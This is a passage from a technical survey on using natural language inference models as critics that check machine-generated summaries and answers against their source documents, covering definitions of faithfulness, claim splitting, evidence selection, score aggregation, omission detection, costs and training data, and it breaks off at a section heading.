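# Entailment models as critics: checking generated text against its source documents

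## What does it mean for a text to follow from its source?

Language models write many texts that should be based on documents, such as summaries of news articles, answers drawn from a company's files, and reports on research papers. Some sentences in these texts have no basis in the documents, and a reader who has not read the documents cannot tell which. Natural language inference (NLI), which researchers have studied under various names since the early 2000s, offers a partial remedy. An NLI model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. If the first is the source document and the second is a sentence from its summary, the prediction serves as a check on that sentence. The value of the check depends on what "follows from" means, and researchers have defined it in more than one way.

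### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, and factual if its claims are true. People often use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which has caused much confusion.

A claim can be true and still unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language model's summary that mentioned "the 2016 London mayoral election". The election did take place in 2016, but the source, a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, never gives the year. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark of model-written summaries, uses the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this statement is faithful, even though the statement is false. Bao and colleagues count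 the true correction, "water is odorless", as a hallucination.

People write unfaithful summaries too. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist, and asked three annotators to mark whatever the article did not support. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word. The summaries were originally the articles' introductions, so they often included facts that the body did not repeat. The researchers presumed these additional facts to be true.

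Researchers disagree about whether a checker should accept additions that are true but not supported by the source. Maynez and colleagues think a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still factual. In *TRUE*, a comparison of checking methods across eleven datasets, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) count only what the source supports, regardless of what is true in the real world. They argue that a judgment of truth depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever makes it, whereas two people can at least look at the same document. Another, more practical reason is that a model given only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

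The strict view's drawback depends on how often additions are true, and the evidence on this has shifted. Over 90% of the additions that Maynez and colleagues found in machine summaries were wrong. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a 2022 survey by Li, Wu and colleagues, cites later work in which more than half of the added entities (people, places, dates and the like) were factual. The two figures measure different things, and both come from models that are now old. Still, a model that has learned more about the world will probably add more true information, and a strict checker will flag all of it.

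### Contradicting and adding

An unfaithful claim can contradict its source or add information that the source doesn't contain. Li and colleagues illustrate both errors with a passage reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. The claim "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" contradicts the passage. A summary that places the COVID-19 vaccine trials in China adds information, because the passage doesn't name a country for them.

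Errors that contradict the source are usually called "intrinsic" and errors that add to it "extrinsic", but researchers define these terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it is built from material in the source, whether or not it contradicts the source. Their example is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had held it. Li and colleagues call an error intrinsic only if it contradicts the source. Bao and colleagues do too, but they reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are also untrue and put additions that a reader would accept or welcome in a separate "benign" class. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors are therefore hard to compare across studies. The terms "contradicting" and "adding" avoid this problem because they describe only how a claim relates to the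 source.

### The inference task

NLI turns these relations into a classification problem. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text being tested. The model assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither is true.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) defined the labels through instructions to paid workers. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The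 pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The entailment runs in only one direction, since animals can be outdoors without two dogs running through a field.

The standard behind the labels is informal. The US standards institute NIST, which took over a series of public competitions on the task, gives the usual definition in its guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). They say that a premise (T) entails a hypothesis (H) if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". This wording deliberately does not require certainty. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised the first competition and described it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They discuss a news sentence about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, paired with the hypothesis that he died in 1993.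 He could, in theory, have lain wounded until 1994, but they counted the pair as an entailment because no ordinary reader would take the sentence that way.

In logic, a premise entails a conclusion only if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Defining Textual Entailment* that this definition is both too broad and too narrow for ordinary text. It is too broad because a premise that contradicts itself logically entails every sentence. Bao and colleagues had to discard source passages that were inconsistent with themselves, and a strictly logical checker would have approved any summary of those passages. The definition is too narrow because it excludes conclusions that readers ordinarily draw. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly entail that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could one day belong to another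 country. "Most of the passengers survived" does not entail that some died, since it would still be true if all of them had survived, yet any reader gathers that some did die.

Korman and colleagues also criticize the informal definition. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that he is reading something, but that inference has nothing to do with lions. They propose that a premise entails a hypothesis if a reader would typically be *justified* in inferring what the hypothesis expresses from what the premise expresses. This definition ties the inference to the content of the premise, and to what readers have good reason to conclude rather than what they happen to conclude. Korman and colleagues also point out that, unlike logical entailment, textual entailment can be undone by adding information to the premise. If "in fact, all of them did" is added to the sentence about the passengers,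 readers can no longer infer that some died. A checker given one sentence of a document may therefore give a different result from one given the whole document.

### Four claims about one passage

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source P supports a statement s if a generic listener would agree that "According to P, s". One of their example passages gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 minutes for *The Two Towers* and 201 minutes for *The Return of the King*. The last claim in the table below is theirs, and the others show the simpler cases.

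| Claim | Relation to the passage | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| *The Two Towers* lasts 179 minutes. | paraphrase | entailment |
| *The Return of the King* lasts 170 minutes. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Peter Jackson directed all three films. | addition | neutral |
| The whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. | inference with background knowledge | disputed |

Many readers know that the claim about Peter Jackson is true, but "according to the passage, Peter Jackson directed all three films" is plainly wrong because the passage contributes nothing to the claim. The NIST guidelines allow background knowledge to help a text entail a hypothesis, but the knowledge alone is not enough.

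The passage does contribute to the 558 minutes, since its three figures add up to that number. But a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the passage never mentions. The reader must also assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, although the passage gives the edition only for the first film. Someone who grew up with the films will fill in both points without noticing. A careful reader who has never heard of them may object that the passage supports only the sum of three numbers.

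Both readers have understood the task, but the guidelines allow common knowledge without saying exactly how common it must be. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, give as examples that a country's capital lies in that country and that its prime minister is one of its citizens. Which films belong to a trilogy is less commonly known. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues allows for this difference, because it requires the listener to agree only "with a chosen level of confidence" and doesn't fix that level. Readers also disagree about things other than background knowledge. Giampiccolo and colleagues found that their annotators mostly disagreed where the hypothesis was more specific than the text, for instance where it stated as fact what the text gave as one person's opinion.

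Even the contradiction in the table depends on the claim and the passage being about the same cut of the film. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same sinking and are neutral otherwise.

### From three labels to two

Much of this difficulty disappears in summary checking, because the difference between contradiction and neutral rarely matters. In both cases the source does not support the claim, so the usual practice is to label entailment "supported" and everything else "unsupported". Honovich and colleagues converted their datasets this way, counting both refuted and neutral claims as inconsistent with the source, reasoning that people who filter out unfaithful text need a yes or a no. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper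 on detecting and explaining such errors, likewise maps both "not attributable" and "contradictory" to hallucination.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the rule down formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊨ ¬c that R contradicts c, and R ⊭ c only that R does not support c. The last condition is weaker than contradiction, since a claim can lack support without meeting any opposition. An answer then fails on faithfulness if it contains

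- at least one claim c with R ⊭ c,

and it fails on factual correctness if it contains

- at least one claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or at least one specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

The two tests give different results for an answer that is correct and adds a true detail missing from the reference. Such answers are common when the reference is only a few words long, as in many question-answering benchmarks. Valjakka and colleagues found that labeling by support alone rejects many good answers in these cases. They do not extend the criticism to summaries, where faithfulness is often the goal.

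The choice can also change how models rank. Bao and colleagues ranked ten language models from 2024 on summaries that were hard to check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth by the share of summaries with an outright unwanted error, but fell to a tie for seventh when questionable and benign additions also counted, because it added so much harmless material. A team that uses such a ranking to pick a model should know whether it counts only unwanted errors or these additions too.

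### Critics and how to score them

A critic is any model that checks claims against evidence, meaning the part of the source it receives. An entailment critic is a classifier trained for this one decision, and it is usually much smaller than the model that writes the text. An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to do the same task. In the *FaithLens* prompt, for example, the task is to decide whether the document at least "strongly implied" the statement. A critic loop drafts a text, checks its claims and revises those the critic flags as unsupported, once or repeatedly.

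A critic can err by flagging a supported claim (a false alarm) or by failing to flag an unsupported one (a miss). Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a critic flags 12 claims, 8 of which are unsupported. It has raised 4 false alarms and missed 2 unsupported claims.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the critic catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. For example, a critic that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant error may have perfect precision.

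Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when errors are rare. The critic in the example scores 94%, but one that never flags anything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of unsupported claims that the critic flags (80%) and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone (86 out of 90, or about 96%). By this measure, the critic in the example scores about 88%, while one that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

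All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most entailment critics return a support score, typically between 0 and 1, and flag any claim that scores below a threshold the user sets. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also wrongly flags more supported ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the share of supported claims wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

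Honovich and colleagues chose the AUC as their main measure because it lets them compare methods without setting a threshold for each. Using a critic in practice requires a threshold, however, and a high AUC does not guarantee good verdicts at the one chosen. In an extreme case, a critic that scores every supported claim 0.95 and every unsupported claim 0.90 has a perfect AUC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines this problem using datasets from the same collection.

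## How is a long answer broken into checks that an entailment model can make?

A generated report may contain dozens of sentences and its sources hundreds, but most NLI models were trained on much shorter texts. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five standard datasets whose average premise lengths range from 17 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words). They later tested it on contracts that average about 2,400 tokens.

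An NLI model can assign a high probability to the wrong answer when the texts are several sentences long. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. When they gave the model both texts whole, it assigned entailment a probability of 0.91. When they paired each document sentence with each summary sentence, the probability of entailment for the last summary sentence was never above 0.04. The support for the first two summary sentences probably hid the lack of support for the third. Length alone can't explain the error, since the document was short.

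A typical checking pipeline splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, chooses evidence for it, scores the claim against the evidence, combines the scores and applies a threshold. Each step can lose information that later steps cannot recover.

### Splitting the text into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, which keeps the writer's own wording, but one sentence can make several statements. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small entailment critic, gives the example of a summary sentence saying that airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, while experts disagree. The sentence makes four statements, because the airlines and the experts each take a position on both weather and labour. In the summarised interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The statement that experts disagree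 about the weather is therefore wrong, but a single verdict on the whole sentence doesn't identify it.

Many checkers split sentences further into atomic claims, which carry one piece of information each, usually by prompting a language model. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that becomes one claim about publishing special relativity in 1905 and another about receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. Other sentences have no obvious place to split. When *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits with those of human annotators, the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT had usually produced more.

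Fine splitting can separate a statement from its qualifications. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing method extracts the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the date or the exclusion. A source that gives a higher total for the whole country would contradict this claim, although it is compatible with the original sentence. But if everything stays in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. *TriQua* attaches the date and the exclusion to the core statement as separate parts, so that a critic can reject one and accept the rest. In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using the main language model in the experiments, the average gap between the automatic score and the human one was 0.082 when parts were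 counted separately and 0.092 when each claim had to pass or fail as a whole.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined texts that a critic judged correctly when whole but wrongly after they were split into claims. Some claims had lost their context, contained vague references or changed in meaning, while others were needless fragments or repetitions. Two popular splitting methods failed differently on a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore, which is designed to extract the smallest possible facts, produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check without knowing what it is a factor in. VeriScore, which keeps only what it classifies as verifiable, dropped the sentence about what the aircraft's success will depend on. Dropping a claim is the more serious failure, because the critic then never checks it.

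Some parts of a text should be dropped before checking, however. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) quote a chatbot that says it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch pancakes. The source supports only the comparison. The annotators labelled the reply faithful because they did not expect a source for a pleasantry, but the source does not entail the whole reply, so an NLI model that receives all of it as the hypothesis could correctly reject it.

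### Making each claim readable on its own

The second claim about Einstein first reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", so the checker has to replace "He" with his name. Researchers call this decontextualization, and it also applies to phrases such as "the company" or "this event" and to relative times such as "the following year".

The rewriting can introduce errors. Liu and colleagues had a language model judge claims extracted from long GPT-4 answers. The claims VeriScore extracted made sense alone more often than TriQua's (98.0% versus 95.4%), but the answers supported fewer of them (97.0% versus 98.5%). Inspection showed that VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the answer. A critic may then flag a detail that the writer did not include.

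Rewriting claims so that they stand alone seems to improve the verdicts little. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite the claims in seven datasets, which changed between 11% and 57% of them. None of the eight critics tested became more accurate, and some got slightly worse. A likely reason is that the evidence was already about the right person or event, so a model could guess whom "he" meant. A search engine doesn't start with that evidence, and a query about a man who received the Nobel Prize in Physics could return a page on almost any laureate. *MiniCheck* therefore still recommends the step for systems that must first find their documents.

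### Choosing the evidence

Giving the critic the entire source can lose evidence, because many NLI models accept only about 512 tokens and the usual remedy is to cut off the rest. Even within the limit, a longer premise can reduce accuracy. Schuster and colleagues found that their model coped with premises somewhat longer than those in its training data but did worse above about 400 tokens.

Laban and colleagues test every source sentence against every summary sentence. For source sentences D₁ to D_M and summary sentences S₁ to S_N, their method fills a matrix whose entry E_ij is the probability that D_i entails S_j. The simpler of the method's two versions keeps only the highest probability in each column, which is the score of the source sentence that best supports that summary sentence.

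Suppose a source has three sentences about a clinic. Claim A is that most patients in the clinic's first month were children, and claim B is that the Leeds clinic treated 400 patients in March. An NLI model might return these scores:

| Source sentence | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| The Leeds clinic opened on 1 March. | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| It treated 400 patients in its first month, most of them children. | 0.95 | 0.35 |
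| The council will review its funding next year. | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Maximum** | **0.95** | **0.35** |

Claim A passes easily. Claim B would fail at a threshold of 0.5, even though it follows from the first two sentences together. One gives the place and the opening date, and the other gives the number of patients in the first month. The matrix has no entry for the two sentences combined. A claim with no support at all could have produced the same column of scores, so no later step can distinguish the two cases.

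Such claims are common in summaries. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used word overlap to estimate that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, draw on more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences were spread over more than five sentences. For summaries of US government reports, 64% of the combinations spanned 15 sentences or more. Using single paragraphs as evidence would miss many of these combinations too.

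A better premise must therefore combine sentences from different places. Schuster and colleagues first score each source sentence separately. They then join the sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores into one premise, and run the model again. They rank sentences by NLI score rather than similarity because a sentence can closely resemble a claim without being evidence for it, as when it introduces a later discussion of whether the claim is true.

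InFusE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, varies the length of the premise. It adds source sentences one at a time, best first, and stops as soon as the probability of "neutral" no longer falls. For claim B, it would start with the sentence about the 400 patients and should then add the one about the opening date, because the two together are enough to judge the claim. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on seven summarization tasks, including scientific papers and meetings. The average AUC was 65.8 for InFusE, 63.8 for the maximum over single sentences, 62.6 for the approach of Schuster and colleagues with a fixed number of sentences, and 58.7 for whole documents. These scores are modest, since guessing would score 50. InFusE can also stop too early when a claim needs many sentences. On short news articles with highly condensed summaries, using the whole document worked about as well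 as InFusE.

The effect of premise length also depends on the NLI model. Laban and colleagues first tried a model trained only on MNLI, a general NLI dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 56.4% when it compared whole documents with whole summaries, and 70.3% when it scored sentence pairs and the scores were combined using the maximum. They then tried a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset in which small changes to the evidence reverse the label. It scored 72.1% with both methods. Scoring sentence pairs improved this model's accuracy only when they also changed how they combined the scores.

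### Scoring each pair

The NLI model returns three probabilities for each pair, and most checkers use only the one for entailment. Steen and colleagues tested subtracting the probability of contradiction from it. Suppose two claims both have an entailment probability of 0.05, but the probability of contradiction is 0.05 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Their scores after subtraction are 0.00 and −0.85, so the second claim ranks well below the first.

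Distinguishing a contradiction from an addition is useful even when the verdict is only "supported" or "unsupported", because the entailment model is imperfect and its contradiction labels are more reliable than its neutral labels. In the TRUE collection, about 2,700 faithful texts received an entailment score near zero. Steen and colleagues found that the model had classified almost all of them as neutral, while nearly every text it classified as contradictory was unfaithful.

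The subtraction raised the average AUC by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On two other datasets it fell by about one point, which was within the margin of error. The dialogue datasets probably gained most because chatbot replies often contain harmless remarks that no source supports, and these are neutral rather than contradictory.

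Laban and colleagues split summaries and their sources into sentence pairs and found that adding contradiction scores to entailment scores helped little. It improved two of their three NLI models by a point or less and slightly hurt the best one. Steen and colleagues, by contrast, had compared each text with its whole source. When every summary sentence is paired with every source sentence, most pairs are unrelated, and a model may predict a contradiction between two sentences that merely describe different events.

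### Combining the scores

A checker usually combines the scores from the pieces of evidence for each claim into one score for that claim. If it must give a verdict on the whole text, it then combines the claim scores.

The maximum is the natural way to combine scores across pieces of evidence, because one good source is enough to support a claim. *MiniCheck* applies the same rule to whole documents and accepts a claim if any of them supports it. But each additional piece of evidence gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. Suppose a model wrongly gives a high score to one in a hundred irrelevant sentences. The contracts that Schuster and colleagues tested average about 80 sentences. If the errors are independent, an unsupported claim about a contract of that length has a 55% chance of receiving a high score from at least one sentence.

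Laban and colleagues noticed this sensitivity to single extreme scores and built a second version of SummaC that uses the whole column. It sorts the scores for a summary sentence into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1 and counts the scores in each. With five bins instead of 50, the scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small convolutional layer, with one learned weight per bin, turns the counts into one score for the sentence, and the method averages the sentence scores over the summary. The layer has so few weights that 10,000 artificial examples of consistent and inconsistent summaries were enough to train it.

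On six datasets of news summaries, the learned version averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy and the maximum averaged 72.1%. The best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers from the source and the summary, averaged 69.4%. An NLI model applied to whole documents averaged 61.3%, but it was trained only on MNLI, so the learned version's 13-point lead over it comes from better training as well as from the matrix.

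The learned version has not kept its advantage on newer data. On the ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, it scored 62.1% and the plain maximum scored 67.9%. Zhang and colleagues also found the maximum better on average, and concluded that the learned version does not generalize well across summarization tasks. The learned version also does not solve the problem of claim B, because its counts show that two sentences gave middling scores but not whether they support different halves of the claim or the same half.

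The next choice is how to combine the claims' scores. In the clinic example, scores of 0.95 and 0.35 have a mean of 0.65 and a minimum of 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.5 the text would pass on the mean but not on the minimum. SummaC uses the mean, which suits comparing summarizers but can hide a single error. If nineteen sentences score 0.95 and an invented one scores 0.05, the mean is still about 0.9.

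The minimum matches the definition of faithfulness, which requires support for every claim. *CLATTER* (2025) prompts language models to apply this rule, marking a whole claim as unsupported if any part is neutral or contradicted. However, the minimum produces more false alarms. A critic that correctly accepts 95% of supported parts will accept a fully supported four-part sentence only 81% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean as a compromise. It gives extra weight to low scores and comes to 0.51 in the clinic example, which barely passes.

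A critic meant to find errors can skip this last combination and report each claim separately, but it still needs a threshold. *MiniCheck* uses 0.5 everywhere, on the grounds that most critics return scores close to 0 or 1, so small adjustments change little. Laban and colleagues instead chose a threshold for each dataset from labelled examples. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also sets its threshold from labelled claims, but a language model supplies the labels, so any systematic mistakes in them will carry over into the threshold. Any such threshold is specific to the pipeline that produced the scores, so a team that switches from sentences to atomic claims, or from the mean to the minimum, should set it again.

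### Whether atomic claims improve the verdicts

Splitting sentences into atomic claims has mostly not improved the verdicts of strong critics, even though atomic claims resemble the short hypotheses in NLI datasets and so should be easier to judge. In the experiments for *MiniCheck*, splitting raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-4 from 75.3% to 75.6%, improved some smaller critics by about a point, and lowered the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%. Sentences typically contained two to four atomic claims, so splitting required two to four times as many checks. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain. The MiniCheck models may need it less than others because their training examples required them to check several facts at once.

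Hu and colleagues found that the strength of the critic explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weaker critic, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a larger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%. A weak critic gains more from easier questions than it loses through bad splits, while a strong one could already answer the harder question. The results also depend on the number of claims. On ChatGPT's answers to knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with about five claims per answer but fell to 57.9% with about nine.

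Newer models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, on short claims with the relevant evidence. The larger version reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.2 on whole claims and 85.9 with TriQua, the best of three splitting methods. The smaller version scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. Splitting made the checks too strict because a claim was rejected if any part of it was. Some of the apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the test data.

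Splitting a claim is easier to justify when its parts need different evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the evidence for each. Splitting helped significantly when each part came with its own evidence, but made no difference or did harm when they repeated the same block of evidence for every part. An automatic pipeline would have to find the evidence for each part without annotators.

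Whether splitting helps also depends on the type of text. When Zhang and colleagues split summary sentences, the AUC rose from 54.1 to 59.3 for chemistry papers, whose summaries pack a lot into each sentence, and fell from 76.2 to 73.3 for a set of news summaries made largely of copied sentences. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed splitting rule works poorly because texts vary in how densely they pack their facts. Leaving dense sentences whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that passed because the evidence supported part of them.

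The sentence is therefore a sensible default unit to check when the critic is strong and has the right evidence. Atomic claims are still useful for finding documents and for showing a reviser which words to change, even if they don't make the verdict more accurate.

### Reversing the direction to find omissions

All the checks so far test whether the source entails the text, so a text can pass them all and still leave out something essential. In Laban and colleagues' example, deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.985. Deleting one of the two remaining supported sentences would then leave the score almost unchanged, at 0.98 or 0.99.

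An entailment model can detect omissions if the source and the generated text swap roles as premise and hypothesis. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, do this for text generated from database entries. They first use a template to convert each entry into a plain sentence. To find omissions, they use the generated text as the premise and each fact as a separate hypothesis. To find additions, they use all the facts together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis.

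In one example, the input has two facts: Blue Spice is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The entailment model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location, but 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so the second of these counts as omitted. In the other direction, the model gives a probability of 0.11 that the facts entail the text, because neither fact is about children. The method therefore reports both an omission and an addition.

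On restaurant descriptions like this one, the method matched a hand-written checking script 93% of the time on whether a text was correct. Agreement fell to 87% when every fact used the same generic template, so the wording of the hypotheses matters. On a more varied dataset, the method agreed with human ratings 78% of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged that their method had been right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the others, which suggests that its real accuracy is higher than these agreement rates.

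The reversed check works here because the text is supposed to mention every fact. A summary is meant to leave out most of its source, so the same check would report hundreds of omissions. Dušek and Kasner advise testing such texts only for additions, unless there is a list of the facts the writer was meant to include.

Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues (2024) used such a list in *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*, where systems had to merge highlighted passages from hotel and business reviews into one text that covered all of them. An NLI score for faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of faithfulness, but only 0.09 with human ratings of coverage, where 0 means no relation. Omissions therefore need a separate check, and Slobodkin and colleagues trained a model for it. A reversed NLI check worked about as well but took much more computing time and memory.

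### How many checks one text needs

The number of checks is the number of claims multiplied by the number of pieces of evidence for each. *MiniCheck* reports that biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each, and that comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. If each document had 20 sentences and the checker compared every fact with every sentence, the total would be 2,600 to 4,100. Reversed checks for omissions would add to that total.

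Small NLI models make such numbers manageable. On a single graphics card, SummaC processed about 430 news articles a minute with their summaries, even though the articles averaged 33 sentences. Whole-document NLI processed 6,200 a minute. The difference is smaller than the number of sentence pairs would suggest, partly because the compute these models need grows faster than the length of the input, so short checks take disproportionately little. The checks can also run in parallel. The method of Steen and colleagues needs only one call per text, or 15 if it averages repeated predictions to make the score more stable.

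The extra checks are expensive when the critic is a large general model. At 2024 prices, running GPT-4 on the 13,000 test claims in *MiniCheck* cost $107, and splitting them into atomic claims raised the cost to $212. The best MiniCheck model checked the unsplit claims for $0.24.

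## How is a model trained to spot unsupported claims?

A critic learns from labelled examples, but the general NLI datasets contain few of the errors that language models make. SNLI, by Bowman and colleagues, is built on photo captions. MNLI (2018) covers more kinds of text and has about 393,000 training pairs. Both consist of short texts. ANLI (2020) uses whole paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia, and its annotators tried to write hypotheses that models of the time would misclassify. People wrote the hypotheses in all three datasets.

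Errors in machine-written text can look quite different. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) quotes a summary about "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days". In the source article, Nyia Parler is the man's mother, whom the police wanted to charge. Nearly every phrase in the summary comes from the article, but the summarizer joined them incorrectly.

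Kryściński and colleagues measured how well general NLI data prepares a model for such cases. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on MNLI and tested it on 503 summary sentences they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. More NLI data and larger models help only somewhat. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of mostly machine-written claims, *MiniCheck* reports 61.4% for a model trained on all of ANLI. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million NLI examples, scored 61.0%.

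Most training sets for critics contain errors that researchers produced on purpose, because having people label real errors is slow and the labels are unreliable. Kryściński and colleagues tried paid online workers but gave up because the workers agreed with each other too rarely. An earlier team had needed twelve annotations per example to reach good agreement. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from making the deliberate errors harder to spot.

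### From rule-based errors to pooled datasets

To train their critic, FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues took single sentences from news articles, which the articles support by definition. They made more supported examples by translating sentences into another language and back. They used simple rules to make unsupported examples, swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or adding or removing a "not". In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They also deleted or repeated random words in both kinds of example, so that the critic would tolerate the clumsy phrasing that summarizers produced at the time.

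With the same BERT model, this data raised balanced accuracy from 51.5% to 74.2%. A second version, which also marked the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the summary, scored 72.9%.

The rules can produce sentences that look wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article, such as one in which Bordeaux coaches a football team. A model trained on them can learn to detect odd sentences instead of missing support. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) cites later studies which found that FactCC worked well mainly on easy cases, where faithful summaries copied the article closely and unfaithful ones did not. The errors in its training data also varied too little and did not resemble those in more freely worded summaries.

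Utama and colleagues trained a language model to write false summaries that read like real ones. They blanked out parts of a human-written summary, gave the model a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary, and trained it to fill the blanks correctly. After training, they removed the correct phrases from the list, so the model had to use wrong ones. It turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", a fluent sentence built from the article's material. For errors that add information, they also withheld the correct phrases during training, so the model learned to invent plausible replacements.

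Utama and colleagues added 100,000 of these examples to MNLI. Critics trained on the combined data outperformed those trained on earlier document-level datasets on four benchmarks of summary errors. They attribute the improvement largely to the variety of errors in the examples. However, all the examples came from news articles.

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) gets varied training data by combining existing datasets. Its 4.7 million examples come from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and summarization. The 355-million-parameter model scored 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC, the best earlier critic in that comparison. The gain is modest for so many examples, few of which were designed to teach the skills that critics lacked most.

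### MiniCheck's missing sentences

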